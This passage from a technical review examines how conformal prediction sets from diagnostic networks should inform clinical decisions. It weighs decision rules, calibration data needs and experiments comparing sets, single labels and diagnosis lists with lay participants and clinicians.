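- check whether the set contains the likeliest diagnosis, nevus, and treat it as confirmed
- choose only within the set, which means dropping the other conditions and rescaling the rest to 94% nevus and 6% melanoma
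- spread belief evenly, with 50% for each diagnosis
- pick the action whose worst loss within the set is smallest.

Each strategy leads to a different action:

| Strategy | Action | Average loss if 30% have melanoma | Average loss if 5% have melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check own diagnosis | Send home | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| Choose within the set | Recheck | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Spread belief evenly | Biopsy | 7.1 | 5.4 |
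| Minimize the worst loss | Wide removal | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A doctor who treats nevus as confirmed overlooks that the set also contains melanoma. Rescaling is more sensible, but it doesn't account for the network having rated melanoma as plausible, which should usually make the doctor more suspicious.

### A guaranteed limit on the loss

Minimizing the worst loss looks extreme in this example, but it is the right rule for one particular aim. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who wants a limit on the loss that holds for a chosen share of patients, say 95%. For a patient with features X, the doctor picks an action a(X) and states a limit v(X). If L is the loss, the requirement is

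P(L(a(X), Y) ≤ v(X)) ≥ 0.95,

and the goal is to make the average limit as low as possible. Kiyani and colleagues express this in terms of utility, where higher is better, so their version guarantees a minimum utility. In finance, this kind of target is known as value at risk.

They prove that prediction sets are all that such a person needs. Suitable sets with 95% coverage, combined with the worst-loss rule, always achieve the best possible average limit. The proof goes in both directions:

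1. Take any sets with 95% coverage. For each patient, choose the action with the smallest worst loss in the set, and state that loss as the limit. The loss stays within the limit whenever the set contains the diagnosis, so the limit holds for at least 95% of patients.
2. Now take any actions and limits that meet the requirement. For each patient, list every diagnosis for which the action's loss would be within the limit. The list contains the true diagnosis exactly when the limit holds, so the lists have at least 95% coverage. No loss on the list exceeds the limit, so applying the worst-loss rule to the list does at least as well as the original action. (Empty lists need a small adjustment.)

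*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a single patient, using sets with conditional coverage. In both versions, the best sets depend on the table of losses. Ordinary 95% sets also give a valid limit, but that limit may be higher than necessary.

This aim suits a hospital that wants to promise a minimum standard for 95% of its patients and protects the rest in some other way. It is a poor fit for melanoma because it ignores how large the losses are in the remaining 5%. If a patient has a 4% probability of melanoma, sending the patient home has a 96% chance of causing no loss, so it is the best action under a 95% guarantee. But the expected loss from sending the patient home is 4.0, compared with 2.6 for a recheck.

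Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct for this by minimizing the largest expected loss that is compatible with the coverage. For each action, this is

worst loss inside the set + α · (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term applies only if the worst loss outside is larger. If the set is {nevus} and α is 0.05, sending the patient home scores 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5, and a recheck scores 1 + 0.05 × 39 = 2.95. The doctor should therefore recheck, whereas the rule of Kiyani and colleagues would send the patient home. The formula assumes 95% coverage for patients with exactly these features, which no method can guarantee in general, so Wang and Dobriban tested it with ordinary marginal coverage.

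Both groups used chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions, including no action and further testing. In the experiment by Kiyani and colleagues, choosing actions from recalibrated probabilities resulted in no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. Their method reduced this to under 10% at a 2% error rate, and average utility fell by less than 5%.

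The table of utilities explains part of this difference. For a healthy person, testing scored 6 points lower than taking no action. For a COVID-19 patient, taking no action scored 8 points lower than testing. If the patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, taking no action is therefore the best choice on average until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. A heavier penalty for missed disease would have led to more tests from the same probabilities.

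When Wang and Dobriban multiplied the loss from severe mistakes by ten, the average loss of Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply at higher error rates. Wang and Dobriban's method almost eliminated the worst mistakes, and its average loss was nearly as low as that from acting on the probabilities.

### How much data do good probabilities need?

A second argument for sets is that well-calibrated probabilities over many diagnoses require far more data than conformal sets do. In the strictest sense, calibration means that among all patients who get the same list of probabilities, the diagnoses occur at exactly those rates. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that the amount of data needed for this tends to grow exponentially with the number of diagnoses. Even with every probability rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 1,001 possible lists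 for five diagnoses and about 20 million for 20. A conformal cutoff is a single number, and a few hundred cases are enough to set it regardless of the number of diagnoses.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because it holds probabilities to full calibration, a much stronger guarantee than marginal coverage. Doctors also rarely need full calibration. Zhao and colleagues propose decision calibration, which requires the probabilities to correctly predict the average loss for anyone choosing among a limited number of actions. The amount of data needed then grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diagnoses.

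They tested this on the HAM10000 skin images, which Mehrtens and colleagues also used, using the example of a hospital deciding whether to treat each patient. Before recalibration, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss predicted from the probabilities. Afterwards, the two almost matched.

Computing time may still be an obstacle. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can check decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of diagnoses. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) studies measures of calibration between a strict one that needs exponentially many cases and a weaker one that does not. The shortage of data seems a weak reason to withhold probabilities in a clinic with seven skin conditions and four possible actions, but a stronger one for a system that covers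 hundreds of diseases.

### What the doctor knows and the network doesn't

A doctor who has examined the patient may have information the network lacks. Suppose the patient says the dark spot appeared the day after an injury, so it is probably a bruise. Among patients with this history, the set {melanoma, nevus} might rarely contain the right diagnosis, even if overall coverage is 95%. A doctor who ruled out every diagnosis outside the set could operate on a bruise.

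Probabilities have the same weakness, since they are calibrated only for the information the network used. Unlike a bare set, though, they give the doctor numbers to adjust. Suppose the network gives melanoma a 20% probability, and the patient then shows old photographs in which the mole looks the same as it does now. If such a history is a tenth as common with melanoma as with nevus, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.025 and the probability to about 2.4%. This assumes that the history and the network's photograph are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. With the losses above, the doctor would now recheck instead of doing a biopsy.

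Hullman and colleagues argue that designers should take the expert's knowledge into account. Ideally, the system would give a probability that is correct given both the network's prediction and the doctor's.

If the doctor has no information that the model lacks, automating the decision should give the best results on average, because people tend to do worse than statistical models when both have the same information. Liability may still require a doctor to make the final choice.

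### Should doctors have to choose from the set?

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose the opposite in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*: the expert must choose a label from the set, and so doesn't have to judge when to trust the system. The designers tune the error rate α to make the expert as accurate as possible, instead of using it to promise a level of coverage. A low α gives long sets that help little, while a high α gives short sets that more often leave out the right label, in which case the expert can't answer correctly.

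To find the best α, they estimate the expert's accuracy at every possible cutoff. They start from the expert's confusion matrix, which records how often the expert gives each answer for each true label. Suppose a doctor working alone calls 70% of melanomas melanoma, 20% nevus and 10% something else. If the set is {melanoma, nevus}, they estimate that the doctor will correctly identify 70/(70 + 20) = 78% of melanomas.

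This calculation assumes that removing some options doesn't change the doctor's relative preference between the others. In its basic form, it also treats all patients with the same diagnosis as equally difficult for the doctor. Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs with ten possible labels. People working alone were right 94.7% of the time. Their predicted accuracy with the sets was 98.7 to 99.0%, depending on the network, but this was a simulation and nobody used the system. The predicted gains remained under strong violations of the first assumption, partly because many of the sets contained only the correct label.

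Restricting doctors to the set could do more harm than good if they have information the model lacks. At 95% coverage, 5 patients in 100 have a diagnosis outside their set. If the doctor would have diagnosed three of those five correctly without help, the restriction must produce more than three extra correct diagnoses among the other 95 to be worthwhile. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

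Like ordinary coverage, tuning for accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it can favour sets that leave out a rare but dangerous disease.

Conformal sets are not always best, even for accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives an example with three labels in which an expert who must choose between the second and third most likely labels is right 60% of the time. Standard conformal scores add labels in order of probability, starting with the most likely, so they can't produce that set. The best set they can produce contains all three labels, and the expert is then right 49% of the time. However, finding the best sets in general is computationally intractable.

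*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends the idea to several experts, each of whom must choose from the set. For each case, the algorithm uses the experts' confusion matrices to select those who are probably right, then typically takes a majority vote. In simulations based on real people's labels for everyday images, this was more accurate than using randomly chosen experts.

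The method assumes that experts make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for doctors with similar training who look at the same photograph. It also excludes any expert whose first answer is outside the set. If only one of several doctors had asked about the injury and suspected a bruise, the algorithm would ignore that doctor's answer.

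## Do people decide better with a set than with a single label?

People tend to choose better with a prediction set than with a single label when the network's top prediction is wrong, and worse when it is right. The evidence comes from experiments in which people without special training labelled pictures or short texts, or played a game. None of the experiments tested diagnosis by clinicians.

Hullman and colleagues point out that, in principle, a set may make it clearer that several answers fit the available information than a single label with a confidence figure would. But people then have to choose among those answers, and they can choose badly.

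### One label, ten labels or a set

The largest direct comparison comes from Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories, and earned 25 cents for every correct label. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to each of four displays:

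- no help
- the network's first choice and its softmax probability
- the ten most likely labels and their probabilities
- a prediction set with a 95% coverage target, sorted by probability but without the percentages.

Everyone could search the full list of categories, so nobody had to accept the network's suggestions.

Twelve of each person's 16 photographs were of an unfamiliar kind, because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost that the network was not calibrated for. They called a photograph hard if the network gave its correct label a probability below about 0.49. They also separated photographs with shorter sets from those with longer ones. The last three columns show how often people chose the correct label:

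| Photographs | Network's first choice correct | Average set size | One label | Ten labels | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 40% | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 100% | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter sets | 0% | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer sets | 10% | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

People also did better with single labels and top-10 lists than with sets on the easy familiar photographs. On hard familiar photographs whose sets averaged 52 labels, people given the sets were right only 53% of the time.

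A longer display mainly gave people more chances to pick a wrong answer when the model's first choice was always right, but a single label misled them when that choice was usually wrong. In the third row, people without help were right 24% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw one label. In the last row, people without help were right 52% of the time, about as often as with sets and much more often than with either of the other displays.

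Average accuracy across all the photographs was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with a prediction set. This small advantage for sets depends on the researchers' mix of photographs, half of which were hard. On ordinary photographs from the same collection, the network's top prediction was correct 82.5% of the time.

The results also rest on only ten photographs for each combination of familiarity, difficulty and set length. The published margins of error account for differences between participants but not for which photographs the researchers chose. That choice mattered, because people without help did twice as well in the last row as in the third, although the network was less certain about the photographs in the last row. The sets also happened to do somewhat better than usual, containing the correct label for 18 of the 20 hard unfamiliar photographs, while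 coverage on unfamiliar photographs was typically about 80%.

Afterwards, 39% of the participants with sets said they had looked at the suggestions first and then judged them. Another 23% said they had formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was in the set, and 10% said they had used the set only when they had no idea what the picture showed.

Showing people more labels seems to discourage them from looking elsewhere for an answer. On familiar photographs, 90% of the people with sets took every answer from the set, while only 39% of those with a single label always accepted it. On unfamiliar photographs, the shares were 48% and 3%. When people with sets answered wrongly on familiar photographs, the correct label had been in the set 60% of the time.

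Zhang and colleagues also asked what people would pay to use the same display again. The average was $1.70 for one label, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a set, although the displays had raised earnings by only $0.86 to $0.98. Participants overvalued all three displays and valued them about equally, so their valuations are weak evidence of how much a display helps them.

An earlier experiment, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), also compared single labels with sets. Participants trusted the sets more and rated them as more useful. But each group had only 15 people, too few to reliably detect a difference in accuracy unless it was about as large as the standard deviation between participants.

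The choice of images is a more serious problem. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experimenters picked images by hand to highlight cases where the single label was wrong or where their own method produced smaller sets. A set will almost always look better than a label already known to be wrong. The selection also broke exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied to the images people saw.

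### Sets against lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people, also recruited through Prolific. Participants identified everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to no help, 50 to a top-3 list and 50 to conformal sets. After 20 practice rounds, each person answered 50 questions, or 100 in the object task.

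To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top-3 lists missed the correct label in the calibration data, then used that rate as the error rate for the sets. Participants saw all the possible labels and could choose any of them. The lists and sets did not show probabilities or rank the labels by likelihood.

| Task | Possible labels | Model's first choice correct | Average set size | Sets against top-3 lists: p-value | Effect size |
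|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83% | 1.7 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67% | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91% | 1.8 | 0.0008 | 0.7 |

The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants. In the emotion task, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists. People were also more accurate with sets than with no help in all three tasks. Sets made people clearly faster only in the name task, and in the emotion task people without help were fastest on average.

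The researchers used a simpler statistical test than the one they had preregistered, and they tested for a difference in only one direction. All three p-values remain below 0.05 when doubled to allow for both directions.

The trial gives good evidence that sets help people more than fixed-length lists with the same coverage. But the sets were also shorter on average, so the trial can't show whether people benefited from the information in a set's length or simply from having fewer labels to consider.

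The study also can't show that sets are better than single labels, because no group saw a single label with a confidence figure. Sets improved accuracy most when they contained only one label. On those questions, a display that always gave one label might have worked just as well.

The model alone did better than people with sets in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, always choosing the model's top-ranked label would have been right 67% of the time, eight percentage points more than the average person with sets. But participants couldn't do this because they didn't know which label was ranked first. In the object task, people did better than the model even without help.

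### How often people choose from the set

Cresswell and colleagues also measured the adoption rate, the share of answers that people took from the list or set they were shown. In the object, emotion and name tasks, the rate for sets was 95%, 92% and 99%, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. The rate for top-3 lists was 97%, 94% and 99%. The researchers suggest that the varying length of sets may give people a better sense of when to trust them.

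A matching average is weak evidence for this. Someone who rejected 8% of the sets at random would have the same adoption rate as someone who rejected exactly the 8% that were wrong. The wording on the screens may also have encouraged people to match the number. One example was "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed labels, which invites the misreading described in the second section.

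The adoption rate helps show where people went wrong. In the emotion task, people took 92% of their answers from the set but were right only 59% of the time. At least 33% of their answers were therefore wrong labels from the set, which is at least four in five of their mistakes. Higher coverage would have prevented few of these mistakes, and it could have caused others by making the sets longer.

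### Larger sets and a weaker model

Cresswell and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with another 150 people, changing one thing at a time. The first repeated the emotion task with the same model but a less well-tuned conformal method, which raised the average set size from 2.5 to 2.8 labels. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop within the margin of error. People did about equally well with either method when the sets were the same size, but the less well-tuned method produced fewer sets with only one label.

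Second, they repeated the object task with a weaker network, whose top prediction was right 61% of the time instead of 83%. The stronger network improved people's accuracy much more when they saw sets than when they saw top-3 lists. It produces more sets with only one label, whereas a top-3 list has three labels regardless of the network's confidence.

A network can be accurate on average but poor on some categories. For objects on which the network did badly, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, people tended to do worse with sets than without help. A later experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, described in the fifth section, similarly found that sets helped some groups more than others.

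### Requiring people to choose from the set

The paper in the previous section that proposed letting experts choose only from the set tested the idea only in simulations. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested it with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and then pick any remaining label. If the set was empty, people could choose any label in both versions.

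People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the network's first choice. The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every error rate seriously considered for use.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the strict version's higher accuracy by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People rarely found the correct label when the set had left it out, and more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained it. But the second count includes people who picked a wrong label from the set, which the strict version would not have prevented. A better test would count only the people who chose a label outside a set that contained the correct one. The higher accuracy was measured directly and doesn't depend on this explanation.

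The strict version also needs a good error rate, and the researchers designed a way to find one by watching people use the system. Their 120 calibration images allow 120 different cutoffs, which would take many answers to test separately. They assume that someone who finds the correct label in one set would also find it in any smaller set that still contains it, and that someone who overlooks it would also overlook it in a larger set. They can then use each answer to infer what would have happened at many other cutoffs. By starting from the middle cutoff and halving the range each time, they can test all 120 cutoffs once with about seven answers.

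The experiment shows whether this kind of user should be allowed to choose a label outside the set. It doesn't compare sets with single labels as advice, because no group was given just one label that they could accept or reject.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the same idea to a game. They asked 1,600 people to fight a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles by choosing one burning tile to extinguish at each step. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and people could choose only from those with scores close to the best. A single setting controlled how close the scores had to be, and so how much freedom people had.

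At the best setting, people scored about 30% better than people with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI agent on its own. The scores roughly reflect how many tiles caught fire. The researchers seem to have picked the best setting using the same games in which they measured the gain, which would exaggerate the small advantage over the agent.

The choices in the game were not conformal sets and had no coverage guarantee, and nobody played with a single recommended tile. The result supports restricting people's choices in general, but provides little evidence on whether a doctor should see one diagnosis or several.

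### Harm to people who would have been right alone

Restricting people to the options in a prediction set can raise their average accuracy and still turn some correct answers into wrong ones. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as the share of cases in which someone would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

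In an invented example, doctors working alone correctly diagnose 760 of 1,000 patients. The sets leave out the correct diagnosis for 50 patients, 20 of whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly on their own. When the doctors must choose from the sets, they diagnose 850 patients correctly, with 110 patients gaining a correct diagnosis and 20 losing one. The harm is therefore 2%, although accuracy rises by nine percentage points.

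The example assumes that a doctor who would find the right diagnosis among all the options would also find it in a set that contains it. Harm then occurs only when the set leaves the diagnosis out:

harm = P(the unaided answer is right and Y ∉ C(X)).

A hospital could therefore estimate the harm before anyone used the system. It would need only the recorded diagnoses, the sets and the doctors' unaided answers for the same patients.

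Nobody can check the assumption for an individual doctor, because a doctor can't judge the same case afresh both with and without the set. A weaker assumption is that people are at least as likely to find the right label in a smaller set as in a larger one when both contain it. Researchers can test this by experiment, and it held in the data from the 2,751 people except on very easy images. But under this weaker assumption, researchers can estimate the harm only as a range, which is often wide.

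Straitouri and colleagues limit harm with conformal risk control, the method from the eighth section. A case counts as harm, with a loss of 1, if the person's unaided answer is right but the set omits the correct label. Otherwise the loss is 0. With a 1% limit and 1,000 calibration cases, each with an unaided answer, at most nine cases may count as harm.

The tests used the distorted photographs, five networks, and a mixture of simulated and real answers. Every system that removed any labels caused some harm. The most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so users had to accept lower accuracy to stay within it. Like ordinary coverage, this definition of harm counts all wrong answers equally.

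People can do worse with a system's suggestions even when they are free to reject them, as everyone was in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. On the hard, unfamiliar photographs with longer sets, people who saw ten labels were right 30% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw none. Some of those who saw ten labels would probably have answered correctly without the list.

### Why the results differ

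The two main experiments seem to disagree partly because they compared sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues compared them with top-3 lists, which were longer, and people did better with the sets. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a single label, and on easy photographs people did worse with the longer sets. Both results make sense if people choose better from fewer labels, as long as the correct one is among them.

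In the second experiment, the displays also differed in that only the single labels and top-10 lists showed probabilities. People may have used a high probability to decide when to accept the first choice, so sets with probabilities might have done better on the easy photographs, but neither experiment tested this.

The number of possible labels also matters because it affects the size of the sets. With 10 or 20 possible labels, the sets averaged about two labels. With 1,000, the averages for different groups of photographs ranged from about 3 to 91. A clinic that uses a network for seven skin conditions is closer to the first situation, while the networks for 114 skin conditions in earlier sections, whose sets averaged 27 to 42 conditions, are closer to the second.

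Whether sets or single labels give better results overall also depends on how often the network is wrong. On the unfamiliar photographs, people did 10 percentage points worse with sets than with single labels when the photograph was easy, and 19 points better on average when it was hard. Sets would therefore give better results overall only if more than about a third of the photographs were hard. The threshold could be quite different for doctors, because they can order more tests and these participants could not.

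Requiring people to choose from the set worked well where, unaided, they were less accurate than the AI. They were nine points behind the network on the distorted photographs and well behind the AI agent in the wildfire game. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, unaided people were more accurate than the model, so the same restriction could have lowered their accuracy. The same could happen with doctors who have information about the patient that the network lacks.

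## What do clinicians do when they are shown a list of diagnoses?

Clinicians take many of their diagnoses from the list they see, even when it leaves out the correct diagnosis. So far, few studies have tested whether a conformal set would make them more accurate. Only one published study seems to have compared sets with single labels among clinicians, and it simulated the AI's advice.

The lay participants in the previous section are a poor substitute for clinicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a test in which an AI dermatology tool explained its reasoning to nearly 800 people. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong, but physicians did not follow this pattern.

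### Cardiologists with sets and single labels

Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other a set of possible diagnoses. The researchers also tested the effect of adding a written explanation. The cardiologists came from several Portuguese institutions, and human experts wrote the explanations (Carreiro, 2024, *Research and Innovation in Healthcare*).

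Cardiologists were significantly more accurate with prediction sets. The effect size was 0.53 in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Explanations improved accuracy further, with an effect size of 0.62. In an earlier summary, Carreiro wrote more cautiously that sets "tend to outperform" single labels and that explanations helped only in complex cases.

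If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect size of 0.53 means that the average cardiologist shown prediction sets was more accurate than about 70% of those shown single labels. But the estimate is imprecise. With 31 cardiologists in each group and one accuracy score per person, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 1.

This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people simulate the output of a system that participants take to be real. It shows how cardiologists respond to a set, but not how much a real network's sets would help them. That depends on how often the network's top-ranked diagnosis is wrong and how often the set then contains the right one. The study also had no group that saw lists of a fixed length, so any list of alternatives might have worked just as well.

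### Ruling a condition in or out

Lu and colleagues, whose study of skin types appeared in the fifth section, also interviewed four clinicians from a large hospital system. The clinicians said that some scans are ordered to rule out a critical condition and others to rule one in, in which case the list of candidates can be very long. Lu and colleagues consider prediction sets well suited to both uses.

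The two uses need different guarantees. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a critical condition. A separate cutoff includes the condition in the prediction sets of 95% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't.

| | Condition in the set | Condition not in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have it | 95 | 5 |
| Patients who don't | 990 | 8,910 |
| Share who have it | 8.8% | 0.06% |

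These sets are good for ruling the condition out. Class-conditional coverage limits the share of affected patients whose set omits the condition, and a hospital that knows the prevalence can work out how likely a patient with such a set is to have it. But more than nine in ten patients whose set includes the condition do not have it, so a doctor cannot treat inclusion as confirmation. Confirming the condition requires a limit on the share of positive calls that are false, such as a limit on the false discovery rate, described in the ninth section.

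Lu and colleagues also point out that some conditions matter little separately but more when they occur together. An ordinary prediction set can't show this, because it lists alternatives for a single recorded diagnosis. A hospital could build a yes-or-no set for each condition. But with ten conditions and 95% coverage for each, all ten sets might be right for only half of the patients. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for all ten requires 99.5% for each.

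One clinician said that someone has to set cutoffs but radiologists don't need to see the numbers, which fits a prediction set shown without probabilities. Two suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some clinical situations. Hiding them would lower coverage among the sets still shown, as it did for breast density in the eighth section. A radiologist might also be reassured by a blank screen.

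Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that AI tends to give a single answer even where they would consider several possibilities. A long prediction set would at least make that uncertainty visible.

### Five diagnoses or one line of reasoning

The other evidence comes from AI lists without a coverage guarantee, so it applies only indirectly to conformal sets. In the most detailed experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 patients, giving 2,020 assessments. For each patient, they saw a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed their own answer instead of choosing from options.

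The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. The first was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third was one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Output | AI's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
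|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (interval 3.2 to 16.3). The small difference between the list and the single diagnosis could easily be due to chance.

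The list's disadvantage arose partly because GPT-4's leading diagnosis was less accurate when it wrote a list. The first entry on the list was right for 13 of the 20 patients, while the diagnosis GPT-4 reached through reasoning was right for 16. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the list's disadvantage disappeared. Radiologists' accuracy was then 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Such high accuracy suggests that the outputs were right for nearly all of these patients, so the comparison is little help in judging how radiologists handle bad advice.

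Radiologists seem to have handled errors worst when they were shown a list. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. With a wrong single diagnosis, they did so 25% and 31% of the time, and with wrong reasoning, 30%. The list percentages are based on only seven patients, the single-diagnosis percentages on five, and the reasoning percentage on four. The seven patients may also have been harder or easier to diagnose correctly than the others.

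After adjustment for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 2.8 times as high with the reasoning as with the list. In a separate analysis that adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts, radiologists with the list scored 4.8 points below those without AI. That result is harder to trust, because the display can change how long people take and how much they write.

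Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's reasoning lets a doctor find the step where it went wrong, while a list of named options looks complete even when it isn't. They cite research showing that people who see a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, tend to overlook causes it leaves out. They expect this effect to be stronger with five options than with fewer.

If they are right, a doctor might be more inclined to look beyond a conformal set of one or two diagnoses than beyond a list that always has five. But a long set could create the same illusion, and a coverage figure of 95% might strengthen it. A hospital could combine the two formats by showing reasoning for each diagnosis in a set. The researchers also think lists could be more useful with more accurate models, and current models are much more accurate than GPT-4.

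### When half of the lists are wrong

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) shows how far a list can change what physicians consider. It analysed an experiment with 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician read 16 case histories based on real patients and had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's ten most likely diagnoses. The AI's list included the right diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases.

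Of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw the list, 70.2% matched an entry on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians who did not see it. Seeing the list therefore raised the match by about 15 percentage points (interval 8.9 to 21.4). The effect was smaller for physicians' first choice (10 points) than for their second and third (18 and 19 points). Physicians apparently used the list more to add to their own differential diagnosis than to replace their first choice.

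The match also rose by about 15 points in the eight cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis. In those cases, 56% of the diagnoses made by physicians who had the list were among its wrong entries. The match was still about 30 points lower than in the other eight cases, so the physicians had some sense of when the list was wrong. Some said afterwards that the list had probably influenced them when they couldn't judge it.

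Attending physicians, the most experienced group, changed their answers less, as did physicians who said they didn't trust the AI. In both groups the match rose by less than 10 points, which could be due to chance. The trial's main analysis also linked both groups with fewer commission errors, in which a physician accepts a wrong suggestion. But only four attending physicians saw the list and five worked without it, so the trial can't reliably measure the effect of experience.

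When clinicians looked at the list may explain some of the difference. Most residents and attending physicians said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns had looked at it soon after reading the case. Interns also filled in 94% of the available answer spaces with the list, compared with 83% without it, but a longer differential is better only if the added diagnoses are plausible.

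Sets with 95% coverage would omit the right diagnosis far less often than these lists did. That would prevent many commission errors, but physicians would get little practice in recognizing a wrong set.

### Agreement in virtual primary care

In *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) studied 102,059 routine virtual primary care encounters. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of encounters and chose its top entry in 60.9%. In nearly a quarter, they chose a lower entry, which suggests that they were not simply accepting the first suggestion.

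The 84.2% measures how often the list agreed with the decisions of clinicians who could see it before deciding, not how often the list was right. If every clinician had picked the top entry without reading the patient's history, agreement would have been 100%. In the Japanese trial, seeing a list raised agreement by 15 points even when the right diagnosis was missing from it.

Ba Srada and colleagues also report that the AI's list always included the diagnosis when reviewers agreed on one. This is more reassuring, but reviewers probably agree most often about straightforward cases. Measuring accuracy requires a diagnosis established independently of the list, for example through a biopsy or follow-up.

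### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would use one network and the same mix of patients throughout, and vary only what clinicians see:

- no AI output
- one diagnosis with a recalibrated probability
- a list of the k most likely diagnoses
- a conformal set.

A trial comparing a fixed-length list with conformal sets should give both the same overall coverage, as Cresswell and colleagues did with lay participants. It should also show probabilities with both or with neither, so that any difference in results comes from the varying length of the sets. Dangerous diagnoses would need their own cutoffs, because a careful hospital should not use sets without them.

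The trial should enroll consecutive patients from an ordinary clinic. Spitzer and colleagues took their cases from a medical journal's image quiz, and the Japanese trial showed a wrong list in half of its cases. Neither study shows how doctors behave when most patients have something harmless and most sets contain the correct diagnosis. The trial should also include both novices and experts, as *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) recommends for radiologists. The cardiologists' results suggest that sets help less experienced doctors more.

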